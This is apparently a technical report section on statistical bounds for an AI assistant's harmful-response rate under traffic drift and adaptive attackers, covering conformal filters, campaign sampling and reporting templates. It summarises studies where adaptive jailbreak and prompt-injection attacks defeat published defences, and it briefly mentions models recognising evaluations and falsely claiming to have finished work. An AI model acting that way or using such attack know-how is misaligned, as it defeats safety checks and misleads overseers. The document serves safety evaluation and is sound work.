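If an assistant responds harmfully to every prompt in any given set A and to no others, its harmful-response rate is the probability of drawing a prompt from A. This probability is Q(A) in the test and P(A) in real traffic, and the two can be far apart. If Q(A) is one in a million and P(A) is one half, a test of 3,000 prompts will produce no harmful responses 99.7% of the time, even though half of all real prompts will get one.

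The same argument works with other numbers. Q(A) can be as small as we like, including zero, and P(A) as close to 1 as we like, so no number of clean tests on Q limits r_P. Kaur gives the argument in this general form. For example, A might be everything written in Portuguese, if the developer tested on English logs and then launched in Brazil. The 0.0998% bound on r_Q would still be correct, but to bound r_P, the developer has to assume something about how much P and Q differ.

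### Two assumptions that carry a bound over

The first assumption limits the density ratio d(x), here how many times likelier a prompt is under P than under Q. If it is never more than w, the importance-sampling formula gives

$$r_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\,d(x)\,p(x)\,] \le w\, r_Q$$

If no prompt is more than 50 times as likely in real traffic as in the test, the developer's 0.1% bound becomes 5%. The confidence level stays at 95% because multiplying the bound by 50 adds no chance of error. The worst case is that every failure comes from prompts that became exactly 50 times as likely. That would be unlucky, but a test with no failures gives no information about which prompts cause them.

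The second assumption limits the total-variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of prompts. Since p(x) lies between 0 and 1, its average can't move by more than that distance:

$$r_P \le r_Q + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

This version still holds when traffic includes prompts that the test could never have produced. If 98% of traffic still follows Q and 2% comes from a new voice feature, the density ratio may be infinite, but the distance is at most 2% and r_P is at most about 2.1%. The distance accounts for nearly all of that 2.1%, so for rates near 0.1% this bound is useful only if the traffic has barely changed.

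Combining the two is often better than using either. For any w,

$$r_P \le w\, r_Q + \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,d(x) > w\,]$$

If 99.5% of real prompts are at most three times as likely in real traffic as in the test, and the developer has no such limit for the other 0.5%, then the first group adds at most 0.3% to r_P and the second at most 0.5%, so r_P is at most 0.8%.

A developer who expects the mix of subjects to change, but not the prompts within each subject, can avoid ratios by bounding each subject separately. With ten subjects, 300 clean tests on each and a 0.5% chance of error for each, all ten rates are below 1.75% with 95% confidence. The rate for any mix of subjects is a weighted average of these rates, so it is also below 1.75%. This bound is 17 times the original figure, but it holds even if all the traffic moves to one subject.

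### Reweighting a test when the ratios are known

If the developer knows d(x) for each test prompt, rejection sampling can turn the old test into a smaller test on P. The developer keeps each prompt with probability d(x)/w, without looking at the responses. The remaining prompts are about n/w independent draws from P.

If 3,000 tests produce no harmful responses and w = 50, about 60 prompts remain, and the zero-failure bound for 60 tests is 4.9%. Multiplying the original bound by 50 gave almost the same figure, so knowing every ratio barely helps the developer when the test finds no failures.

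Reweighting helps when failures occur on subjects whose share of the test differs from their share of real traffic. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 responses were harmful, all on a subject that makes up 10% of the test but 1% of real traffic. The largest ratio of real share to test share is 1.1, for the other subjects, so the w-fold rule gives a bound of about 1.5%. Rejection sampling keeps all 2,700 prompts on other subjects and about 27 of the 300 on the risky subject. If three of the harmful responses are among those 27, the bound is about 0.28%.

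### Why density ratios over text are hard to estimate

The ratio in the last example was easy to compute because it depended only on the subject. For whole prompts, nobody can write down the probability that users will send a given message. Counting messages in a log doesn't give a useful estimate, because most messages longer than a greeting appear there once or never.

A domain classifier, a model trained to tell real prompts from test prompts, is the usual way to estimate the ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a probability c of being real, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). This estimate is unstable when c is close to 1, where the ratios are largest. A prompt with c = 0.98 has a ratio of 49, and one with c = 0.99 has a ratio of 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double the bound. The classifier also usually takes an embedding (a list of numbers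 that summarises a text's meaning) as input instead of the text itself. Two prompts with nearly the same embedding therefore get nearly the same ratio, even if the language model refuses one and gives instructions for the other.

Zollo and colleagues tried to allow for such errors. They trained a domain classifier on embeddings and computed a confidence interval for each ratio. They then used the interval midpoints for rejection sampling and loosened the resulting bound to cover the uncertainty in the ratios. They bounded the median toxicity score, using 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as the source and 38,961 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses as the target.

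The bound calculated from the source data alone was 0.00078, which was too low because the median on held-out target prompts was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the median. It also required two error allowances of 5%, one for the ratios and one for the sample. A median is much easier to bound than a rare failure, so the same method would probably be of little use for a rate near 0.1%.

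### Filters calibrated on old traffic

A safety filter's threshold, like a test result, may not be valid for different traffic. Conformal risk control, a method for setting the threshold, assumes that the calibration examples and the next example are exchangeable. They aren't if the calibration examples come from one distribution, Q, and the next example comes from another, P.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a repair for known ratios. The original proof treats each of the n + 1 examples as equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, example i is the new one with probability

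$$v_i = \frac{d(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} d(x_j)}$$

so the proof works again if weighted averages replace plain ones. For a filter, the rule for an acceptable threshold t becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, L_i(t) + v_{n+1} B \le \alpha$$

which is the earlier rule when all the ratios are equal. The ratios need to be right only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. They must be finite, though, so Q has to be able to produce every prompt that P can.

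The rule includes the new prompt's weight, so the threshold changes from prompt to prompt. With 1,000 calibration examples, the ratios add up to about 1,000, so a new prompt that is more than about ten times likelier in real traffic than in the calibration set has a weight above 1%. At a 1% target, the second term alone then breaks the rule, and the filter has to refuse whatever the response is. The guarantee still holds, but users whose prompts were rare in the calibration set are refused more often.

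The textbook's other workable case is label shift, in which harmful responses become more or less common but still resemble earlier harmful responses. The ratio then takes only two values, one for harmful responses and one for harmless ones. Estimating them requires knowing how common harmful responses are in the new traffic, which is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

### How much a guarantee loses when the ratios are unknown

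Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, need no ratios at all. The developer fixes the weights in advance, typically giving less to older examples, and the theorem limits how much of the guarantee drift can destroy. They call this loss the coverage gap. Their theorem is about prediction sets, which fail when they leave out the right answer, but a harmful pass can play the part of that failure. If the examples are independent, the chance of a harmful pass is at most

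$$\alpha + 2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, \mathrm{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1})$$

Here Z_i is calibration example i with its label, Z_{n+1} is the new example, and v_i is now example i's fixed weight divided by the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new example. The proof works by swapping the new example with an old one. If their distributions are nearly the same, the swap is hard to detect and weakens the guarantee only slightly. An old example from a very different distribution weakens it more, unless its weight is small.

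For example, a filter might have a 1% target and 100 labelled examples from each of the last ten weeks, with traffic that moves by a total-variation distance of 0.2 percentage points a week. With equal weights, the average distance is 1.1 points, so the guarantee weakens from 1% to 3.2%. If the weights halve with each week of age, the average distance falls to about 0.4 points and the guarantee is about 1.8%. But the 1,000 examples then have a total weight of only about 200, so the rule lets the filter pass only one harmful example from the latest week, compared with nine from the whole set under equal weights.

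The method's main weakness is that the developer never observes the 0.2 points. Barber and colleagues say that the result is meaningless when the distances are large, and that anyone using the method needs some prior idea of how the data drift. They argue that a rough idea can be enough, because geometrically decaying weights suit any gradual drift. Only the distance between the scores matters, and it can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. If users move from asking about football to asking about an election, the prompts change a great deal, but the filter's harm scores and the human labels may hardly change.

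Weighting by density ratios can correct for a large shift, but only if the ratios are accurate, and bad estimates can break a guarantee that the unweighted method would have kept. Fixed weights preserve the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable, but they protect only against small shifts. In an experiment on electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell well below its 90% target over a long stretch of the record, while the version with fixed weights stayed close to 90%.

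### How far benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur measured how much two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure compared the prompts' words and the other compared their embeddings.

| Average similarity | By shared words | By embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
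| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Part of this difference may only reflect how varied real queries are, since two picked at random may also have almost nothing in common. On a different measure, which compares whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that a developer who uses both benchmarks still can't tell from them what deployment looks like.

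These figures support the basic point that anyone who applies a benchmark result to ordinary traffic needs to justify doing so. A developer can't put them into the formulas above, because none of them is a density ratio or a total-variation distance.

Comparisons with LMSYS-Chat-1M also leave out malicious traffic, since that dataset mostly records ordinary use. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what malicious users type, as its designers intended. Kaur makes no claim either way, and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the question.

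### Rates measured before and after a release

The best evidence on how much ordinary drift matters comes from developers who measured the same failures on live traffic. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed logged prompts to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour for GPT-5.4, then measured the rates after release. Across all the releases studied, the median error was 1.5-fold, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

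Those errors come from flaws in the replay system as well as changes in the prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own traffic. They found that if the replay system had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A similar change in the running example would turn 0.1% into 0.25%.

That result is reassuring, but it comes from one release of one product. The release itself also causes drift, because users try new things with a more capable model. OpenAI lists new tools, world events and seasons as further causes, and found that using the most recent logs reduces the error. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so there is no before-and-after comparison for the rarest harms.

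Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a much larger difference in traffic. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old, had five recent OpenAI models write a new last response to each, and compared the failure rates with those in production. On average, the predictions were within about threefold of the real rates, and 95% were within elevenfold. A developer who tested on WildChat and wanted to allow for an elevenfold error would have to raise a bound of 0.1% to 1.1%.

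Even that allowance doesn't cover every kind of failure. Six of the 19 categories concern failures tied to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Errors in those six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That seems inconsistent with 95% of predictions being within a factor of eleven, so the two figures probably don't measure error in the same way. It makes sense that errors were larger in these categories, though, because WildChat rarely produces the situations in which these failures happen. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved tools.

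### Keeping a bound current after release

Once the assistant is live, the developer can test again instead of using the ratios and distances. They can draw 3,000 recent responses at random and have the judge label them, which gives a new bound for current traffic without errors from a replay system. At a million prompts a day, that sample is 0.3% of one day's responses.

If the developer checks 100 random responses a day for 30 days and none is harmful, the 0.0998% bound still applies to the average rate over those days, even if the rate varied from day to day. It doesn't apply to each day separately, because one day's 100 responses support a bound of only about 3%. If the rate jumped to 1% on the last day, that day's sample would contain no harmful responses 37% of the time.

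Repeated claims need a correction like the one for repeated tests. If a developer calculates a 95% confidence bound each month for a year, using independent samples, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident that all twelve bounds of 0.1% hold, the developer needs 5,478 responses a month, none harmful, instead of 2,995.

Between tests, a domain classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones can show that a bound is out of date, but not that it still holds. If it correctly sorts 60% of an even mix of unseen old and new prompts, the total-variation distance between the two is at least about 20 percentage points, and the old bound needs replacing. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the traffic is unchanged, because a better classifier might have found a difference. A shift confined to one prompt in 1,000 would hardly affect the accuracy,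 but it could double a harmful-response rate of 0.1%.

Reading conversations in which something went wrong also shows the developer which new categories of failure the judge should look for in the next random sample. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find failures from the way users respond to them, because some failures appear only under the full range of real use. Failures that users notice aren't a random sample, so their number gives no bound.

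Because drift can go unnoticed, a bound should have an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. A new model or system prompt ends it. New tools, a launch in another country or a sudden change in the news should prompt a new test, even if the classifier finds nothing. To allow for slower drift, the developer can publish a higher bound than the tests give. With 7,488 clean tests, the bound is 0.04%, so a published bound of 0.1% would still hold after a 2.5-fold rise, the largest in OpenAI's comparison. The developer can only guess how long that margin will last until it has retested a few times.

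## Why the bound fails when attackers choose the prompts

Unlike ordinary users, attackers change their prompts to find the assistant's weak points. The developer's bound of 0.0998% stays correct for prompts from the tested distribution D, however many attackers there are, but it doesn't limit how often attackers succeed.

### The step that fails

The developer's argument has two steps. First, the test shows with 95% confidence that the harmful-response rate r over D is at most 0.0998%. Second, the developer treats the next user's prompt as one more draw from D, so its chance of getting a harmful response is r. An attack breaks only the second step, because the developer finished the test beforehand. The second step requires a prompt drawn independently of how the assistant behaves, but an adaptive attacker chooses each prompt based on how the model or its defences have behaved so far, looking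 for prompts with a high elicitation probability p(x).

If A is the distribution of the attacker's prompts, the success rate per prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\,[\,p(x)\,] \le \max_x\, p(x)$$

and a good enough search brings it close to the maximum. The developer has bounded only an average. Each prompt x adds D(x)p(x) to that average, where D(x) is its probability under D, so the bound limits a single prompt only to

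$$p(x) \le \frac{r}{D(x)}$$

For a prompt that makes up 1% of traffic, this caps the elicitation probability at about 10%. The right-hand side can exceed 1, which leaves no cap, for any prompt rarer than about one in 1,000, and almost every message longer than a greeting is far rarer than that.

Suppose one prompt has a probability of one in a trillion under D and always gets working weapon instructions. It adds one trillionth to r, and random testing would need about three trillion clean prompts to rule it out, but an attacker has to send it only once. The density ratio extends a bound to ordinary changes in traffic, but it doesn't help here because an attacker can make it arbitrarily large. Someone who sends only this prompt makes the prompt a trillion times likelier than it was in the test.

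### An attacker who only redraws

An attacker who learns nothing from the replies can still succeed by trying many prompts. If the assistant's true rate of harmful responses, r, is 0.1% and the attacker draws each prompt independently from D, the chance of at least one harmful response in N tries is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

| Tries | Chance of success at a rate of 0.1% | Chance of success at a rate of 0.01% |
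|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The attacker's 95% chance of success after 3,000 tries comes from the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, because a number of prompts that would probably have produced a failure for the tester would probably produce one for the attacker too. To limit a redrawing attacker to a 5% chance of success over 3,000 tries, the developer would need about 175,000 tests with no failures.

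The bound still has some value against this attacker, because every try is a real draw from D. With a limit of 50 messages a day, one person needs 60 days to make 3,000 tries, but 60 people, or one person with 60 accounts, can make them in one day.

What the attacker gains from the first success depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. If the attacker sends the successful prompt again, the chance that it works again is

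$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)^2\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]}$$

When an attacker gets a harmful response, the chance that the same prompt will work again depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, the second attempt also has a 0.1% chance, and the attacker is no closer to a reliable attack. If instead one prompt in 1,000 always produces a harmful response and the rest never do, the average is still 0.1%, but the attacker now has a prompt that works every time, for anyone.

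### A search that learns from replies

Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response exactly when it has three independent properties, each found in one in ten prompts drawn from D. The harmful-response rate is then 0.1%. If the replies reveal nothing about these properties, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. If each reply shows which properties the prompt already has, the attacker can add them one at a time, in about ten tries each, or about 30 in total.

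With six such properties, the rate falls to one in a million, but the search takes only about 60 tries. Harmful responses become 1,000 times rarer for ordinary users, while an attacker needs only twice as many tries. Real assistants are more complicated, and a reply may reveal much less, but the example shows why there is no fixed conversion from a harmful-response rate to an attacker's effort.

Testers can also use faster, adaptive searches. Kaur's limit on what tests with no failures can show about very rare harms assumes independent trials, and Kaur calls the efficiency of adaptive searches for such harms the most important open question for that result. Finding a failure this way proves that it exists, but a search that finds none counts as only one trial, however many messages it took.

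### What happened to published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates (the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful response) near zero. Under the adaptive attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

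Against two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge probably don't explain the results.

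Those figures describe determined attackers. The researchers gave them large computing budgets to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took, so the rates aren't the chance that a casual user succeeds with one message. The researchers also chose the 12 defences to cover different techniques, so they aren't a random sample of defences in use. Still, a reported rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks was almost no guide to how often these attackers succeeded.

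He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among fixed attacks and the highest among adaptive attacks. On one small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks across the defences. The gap was 11.5 percentage points on a second model and 15.8 points on average across the two models. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

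Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on a subset of 40 that the researchers picked for being vulnerable, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. A fair comparison would use the same 40 cases for both.

He and colleagues also trained a new defence, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models, consistent with seven and nine successes in 240 attempts. If each attack ran on 40 cases, three successes would give an upper bound of about 18%, even if the cases were drawn at random. The older defences did worse, but the people who built this one also ran the attacks. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in the papers that introduced them.

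### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts at the same harmful request. They assume that every request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, then for large numbers of attempts

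$$S(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The tester measures S(n), estimates a from the successes on each request, and extrapolates to N. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 70% will succeed within 1,000 when a is 0.3, but only 52% when a is 0.1, because a smaller a means that more of the remaining requests have almost no chance of success.

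With 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, and 1.25 according to the introduction. A simple baseline was wrong by 12.04 points. They also found that success on the first attempt is a poor way to rank attacks, because one attack started out worse than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

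The forecast assumes independent attempts, so it describes an attacker who keeps trying but does not learn from earlier attempts. Feng and colleagues also point out that a and b are specific to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if the requests do. Like the forecasts from the riskiest prompts, this forecast is an estimate, not an upper bound.

The beta model also shows how much it matters whether an attacker repeats one request or draws new ones. Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is 0.1% and a is 0.3. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen request 3,000 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Drawing a new request for each attempt raises that chance to 95%, because the attacker no longer risks making all 3,000 attempts with a request that almost never works.

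The certified filter in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* had a 2% miss rate on single attempts. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would get through 87% of the time. In the small test with up to 100 variants per attack, no more than 7% of the attacks got through, so the misses were probably concentrated in a few attacks. But the variants weren't designed in response to the filter's decisions. The paper lists adaptive attackers and changes in the mix of attacks among the cases that the certificate doesn't cover, and recommends using the filter as one of several layers of defence.

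### Sampling attackers instead of prompts

One reasonable reply is that attackers are also a population, so a developer can sample them. The developer recruits people or programs to attack the assistant, gives each a fixed budget of time and messages, and counts how many succeed. Each test is now one attacker's whole campaign, so it no longer matters that the messages within it depend on each other.

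If 60 independent campaigns all fail, the zero-failure bound on the success rate per campaign is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

This is a valid 95% bound for attackers drawn from the same population, with the same budget, against the same version of the assistant, but it is far above 0.1%. If each campaign had 100 messages, a developer who counted all 6,000 messages as independent trials would report 0.05%, about 100 times too low. Kaur considers this miscounting the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour.

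Kaur defines an independent replication as a run that starts from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Testers who swap tips break this condition, as does a program that remembers its previous attempts. If 12 people ran five campaigns each, it is safest to count the 12 people rather than the 60 campaigns. If none of them succeeded, the bound is 22%.

A 4.9% bound is also weak when many people attack. If the true rate were 4.9%, another 60 attackers would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show a 95% chance that 1,000 such attackers would all fail, the developer would first need to run about 58,000 campaigns and have every one fail. At one working day each, that is about 230 years of work.

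If one of the 60 campaigns succeeds, the bound rises to 7.7%. The developer will then want to fix the weakness, but the campaigns weren't run against the fixed version.

The bound also doesn't cover attackers with a larger budget than the one tested. Suppose each of the 60 campaigns lasted a day, and a real attacker has a month. If the attacker starts afresh every day and the daily success rate is 4.9%, the chance of success within 30 days can be as high as 78%. An attacker who learns from earlier failures might do better still.

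Testers can seldom draw attackers at random either, because nobody has a list of the people who will attack an assistant next year. The people they recruit by invitation or payment may be more or less skilled than the real attackers. The average success rate also doesn't show how often the best attackers succeed. If one attacker in 50 can always succeed, 60 campaigns have a 30% chance of including none of these people. The 4.9% bound on the average would still be correct, even though those attackers succeed every time.

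Finally, the model under test may recognise the evaluation and behave better than usual. The failed campaigns would then be less informative than they appear from Kaur's control measurement, which is the campaign's success rate against a model known to have the dangerous ability.

### How publication and new tools change the attackers

A campaign bound covers the population of attackers on the day of the test, and one successful attacker can change that population by publishing a working prompt. Suppose 2% of attackers can get past the assistant's safeguards unaided, which is below the 4.9% bound. Then one of them posts the prompt on a forum, and half of the other attackers use it. The success rate is now 51%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

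Ordinary traffic rarely changes this much overnight, and there is no particular reason for it to shift towards prompts that make the assistant fail. Attackers copy prompts that work, so a margin for ordinary drift, such as the 2.5-fold rise in OpenAI's comparison, would be far too small to cover attacks.

New tools have a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks. If automated attacks catch up, a novice using them could attack as well as an expert could before, and a bound measured on novices would no longer apply to them. Cheaper computing also increases an attacker's budget by allowing more attempts.

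Attackers can also learn how a defence works from the developer's own papers and system cards. Security researchers usually assume that attackers have this knowledge. Keeping some details private only delays attackers, because they can find out more by sending prompts.

The developer can respond by repeating the campaigns with new testers for each new version and whenever a working attack becomes public. The testers should know everything that attackers know by then. This gives a sound estimate of how the assistant fares against current attacks, but each bound holds only until someone finds a new attack.

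### Methods that allow any sequence of prompts

Some statistical methods drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts a threshold after every outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) describes it as a repeated game in which a malicious opponent may choose the data. But the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, not each example separately, and the method needs the true outcome after each round.

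For a safety filter that blocks every response with a harm score of t or more, the idea works like this. Let e_i be 1 if response i is a harmful pass and 0 otherwise, let α be the target rate, and let γ be a small step size. After each response, the filter updates its threshold:

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \gamma(\alpha - e_i)$$

A harmful pass lowers the threshold and so tightens the filter, and every other outcome loosens it slightly. Adding up the updates over T responses gives

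$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i = \alpha + \frac{t_1 - t_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, so once the threshold reaches zero the filter blocks everything, and no harmful response can pass until it rises again. The threshold therefore never falls below −γ. If it starts at 1 or less, the number of harmful passes in T responses is at most

$$\alpha T + \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}$$

With a target of 0.1% and a step of 0.01, the filter lets through at most 1,101 harmful responses in a million. This limit holds for any prompts, even if an attacker watches the filter and chooses each prompt to do the most damage. But an early attack can get a larger share of harmful responses through, since the limit for the first 3,000 responses is 104, or about 3.5%. The filter is also loosest after a long stretch in which no harmful responses get through.

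The limit covers how many harmful responses pass the filter, not how severe they are, so all 1,101 could be weapon instructions. It also counts blocked responses as harmless, so a filter that delivers only 1% of its responses meets the 0.1% target even if 10% of those delivered are harmful. Kotte makes the same point about his version of the rule, calling its long-run average an algebraic property of the update and not a guarantee about delivered outputs.

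In Kotte's experiments, moving to a different dataset made this kind of online adjustment miss its target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes he tried, the same number as a fixed threshold. However, the update printed in his paper has the wrong sign. It lowers the threshold after an error, which would make his filter deliver more answers, since it delivers those that score above the threshold. The mistake may be only in the text, but somebody should check the code before relying on the result. A separate monitor that saw every outcome correctly declined to certify any of the 16 cases.

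An average over rounds can also hide a concentrated attack. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions with a set of possible answers, calibrated to contain the right one 90% of the time. This rate, called coverage, fell to 74% when an attacker controlled the messages from other models that each model read alongside the question. In another test, the attacker targeted only the 10% of questions on which a pool of four models was least confident, without knowing the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Comparing old questions with new ones would not have detected the attack, because the questions had not changed.

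Those sets came from a fixed calibration. An online method would react to the errors, but only through their effect on the average. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an average can be uninformative, since a method can hit a 90% coverage target by returning every possible answer in 90% of rounds and no answer in the rest. A filter with a 1% error target could likewise block everything in 99% of rounds and let everything through in the remaining 1%.

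Their own method requires the error rate to approach the target separately for each threshold used and for each group of examples that the user names in advance. A developer could name chemistry questions as a group, so that good results on other questions couldn't compensate for failures on chemistry. The deviation from the target shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds in the group. It is about ten percentage points after 100 rounds, and reaching 0.1 points takes about a million. An attacker can also concentrate on a kind of prompt narrower than any named group.

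When harm has degrees of severity, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that controls the average over the worst rounds instead of all rounds, even if an opponent chooses the losses. After each round, the method adjusts the filter's setting and its estimate of the severity at which the worst rounds begin. Over T rounds, the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, compared with 1/T for an ordinary average, because the worst rounds are few and the method learns from them slowly. With the constants in the paper's theorem, the guaranteed average severity of the worst 5% of rounds can still exceed the target by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a million rounds. The method may do much better in practice.

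Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, objects that a regulated organisation can't wait for a long-run average and needs a certificate that holds at every round. The proposed method runs a betting test, like those used to build confidence sequences, for each candidate threshold and uses the highest threshold certified so far. Khosravi designed it for specialist models trained on tasks whose answers a program can verify, but a program can rarely verify whether a response is harmful.

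### Who reports the error

The filter can tighten only after someone reports that a harmful response got through. Weather and electricity forecasters see the outcome without anyone reporting it, but an attacker who has obtained weapon instructions has no reason to report them.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) comes closer to a chat assistant's situation. It treats the user as an adversary who adapts, and the system gets only partial feedback, such as a yes-or-no reaction to its answer. The method aims to keep the error rate among the system's released answers near a target, but it still needs truthful feedback. Kotte proves that feedback on released outputs alone can't give control that holds at every moment under arbitrary changes. A system that withholds an answer doesn't learn whether it would have been safe, so it has to release some answers to find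 out.

If a judge is fast and accurate enough to label every released response, the developer could instead use it to block harmful responses before users see them. Online adjustment is therefore most useful with a slow judge, such as a team of reviewers whose labels arrive the next day. By then an attacker may have sent thousands of prompts. And if the judge misses a certain kind of harm, it will report no errors of that kind, so the filter will loosen while the attack succeeds.

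### Guarantees for a fixed list of changes

A developer can avoid the need for feedback by assuming limits on what the attacker can do. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) deals with people who alter their inputs to influence a model, as credit applicants might. The user lists the possible alterations in advance, and the guarantee holds for all of them at once.

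Applied to a filter that scores incoming requests for harm, the method has three steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of harmful requests, and compute the harm score of each request and of every version that the listed alterations produce.
2. Keep only the lowest of these scores for each request, since that version is the likeliest to get through.
3. Set the threshold on these lowest scores as in ordinary conformal calibration.

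With 1,000 calibration requests and a target of 5%, at most 49 of the lowest scores may fall below the threshold. The next harmful request then gets through with a probability of at most 5%, even if its sender picks the best alteration on the list. The usual proof still works because the lowest score is computed in the same way for every request. The 5% is an average over calibration sets. For a single calibrated filter, the bound that holds with 95% confidence is about 8.9%.

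The filter has to be stricter than an ordinary one, and a longer list makes it stricter still, so it will block more harmless requests. The list also can't depend on the final threshold, but a real attacker may discover that threshold by trial and error. Csillag and colleagues suggest including in the list the best alteration for every possible threshold.

If the real alteration isn't on the list, Csillag and colleagues calculate that the guarantee weakens by the total-variation distance between its results and those of the closest listed alteration, averaged over requests. If this distance is 0.3, the 5% becomes 35%. If both alterations are deterministic, the distance is 1 for any request where their results differ by even one word, so the guarantee can disappear completely. They therefore recommend listing alterations that include some randomness.

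The method also assumes that the alteration doesn't change the true label. Rewording a harmful request usually meets this condition, but splitting it into several harmless-looking questions might not. The original request must also be exchangeable with the calibration requests. The attacker may choose the wording from the list, but the guarantee no longer applies if they also choose the subject because the filter handles it badly.

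## Writing and checking a published claim

A developer can run a sound test and still publish a claim that nobody can check. For example, "We observed no harmful outputs" omits the numbers a reader needs for the zero-failure formula, even though the developer had them when the test ended.

### What a claim has to state

Kaur offers a template for reporting a test that found no harmful responses. The developer fills in the template's 22 rows once for each category of harm and each model, before using the result in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). The table lists the information a reader needs to check a bound and shows how much of that information the template covers.

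| Item | What the claim should state | In Kaur's template? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt distribution | The source of the prompts and the rule for drawing them | Partly: the procedure, the threat model and the distance from real traffic |
| Unit | Prompt, response, conversation or campaign | Yes |
| Independent tests | The exact number, and how many responses each prompt got | Yes |
| Failures | The exact number, in the same unit | Yes |
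| Judge | Who or what labelled the responses, with its error rates and the counts behind them | No |
| Bound | The figure and confidence level, corrected for dependent prompts and judge errors | Yes, except for judge errors |
| Model version | The weights, system prompt, temperature and filters | Only the model |
| Date | When the test ran and when the claim expires | No |
| Attackers | None, a fixed set of attacks, or people and programs that adapt, with their budget | Partly |
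| Selection | How many versions and test runs came before this one | No |

The missing judge is the most serious gap, since by Kaur's own account a stricter judge gives a higher rate for the same model.

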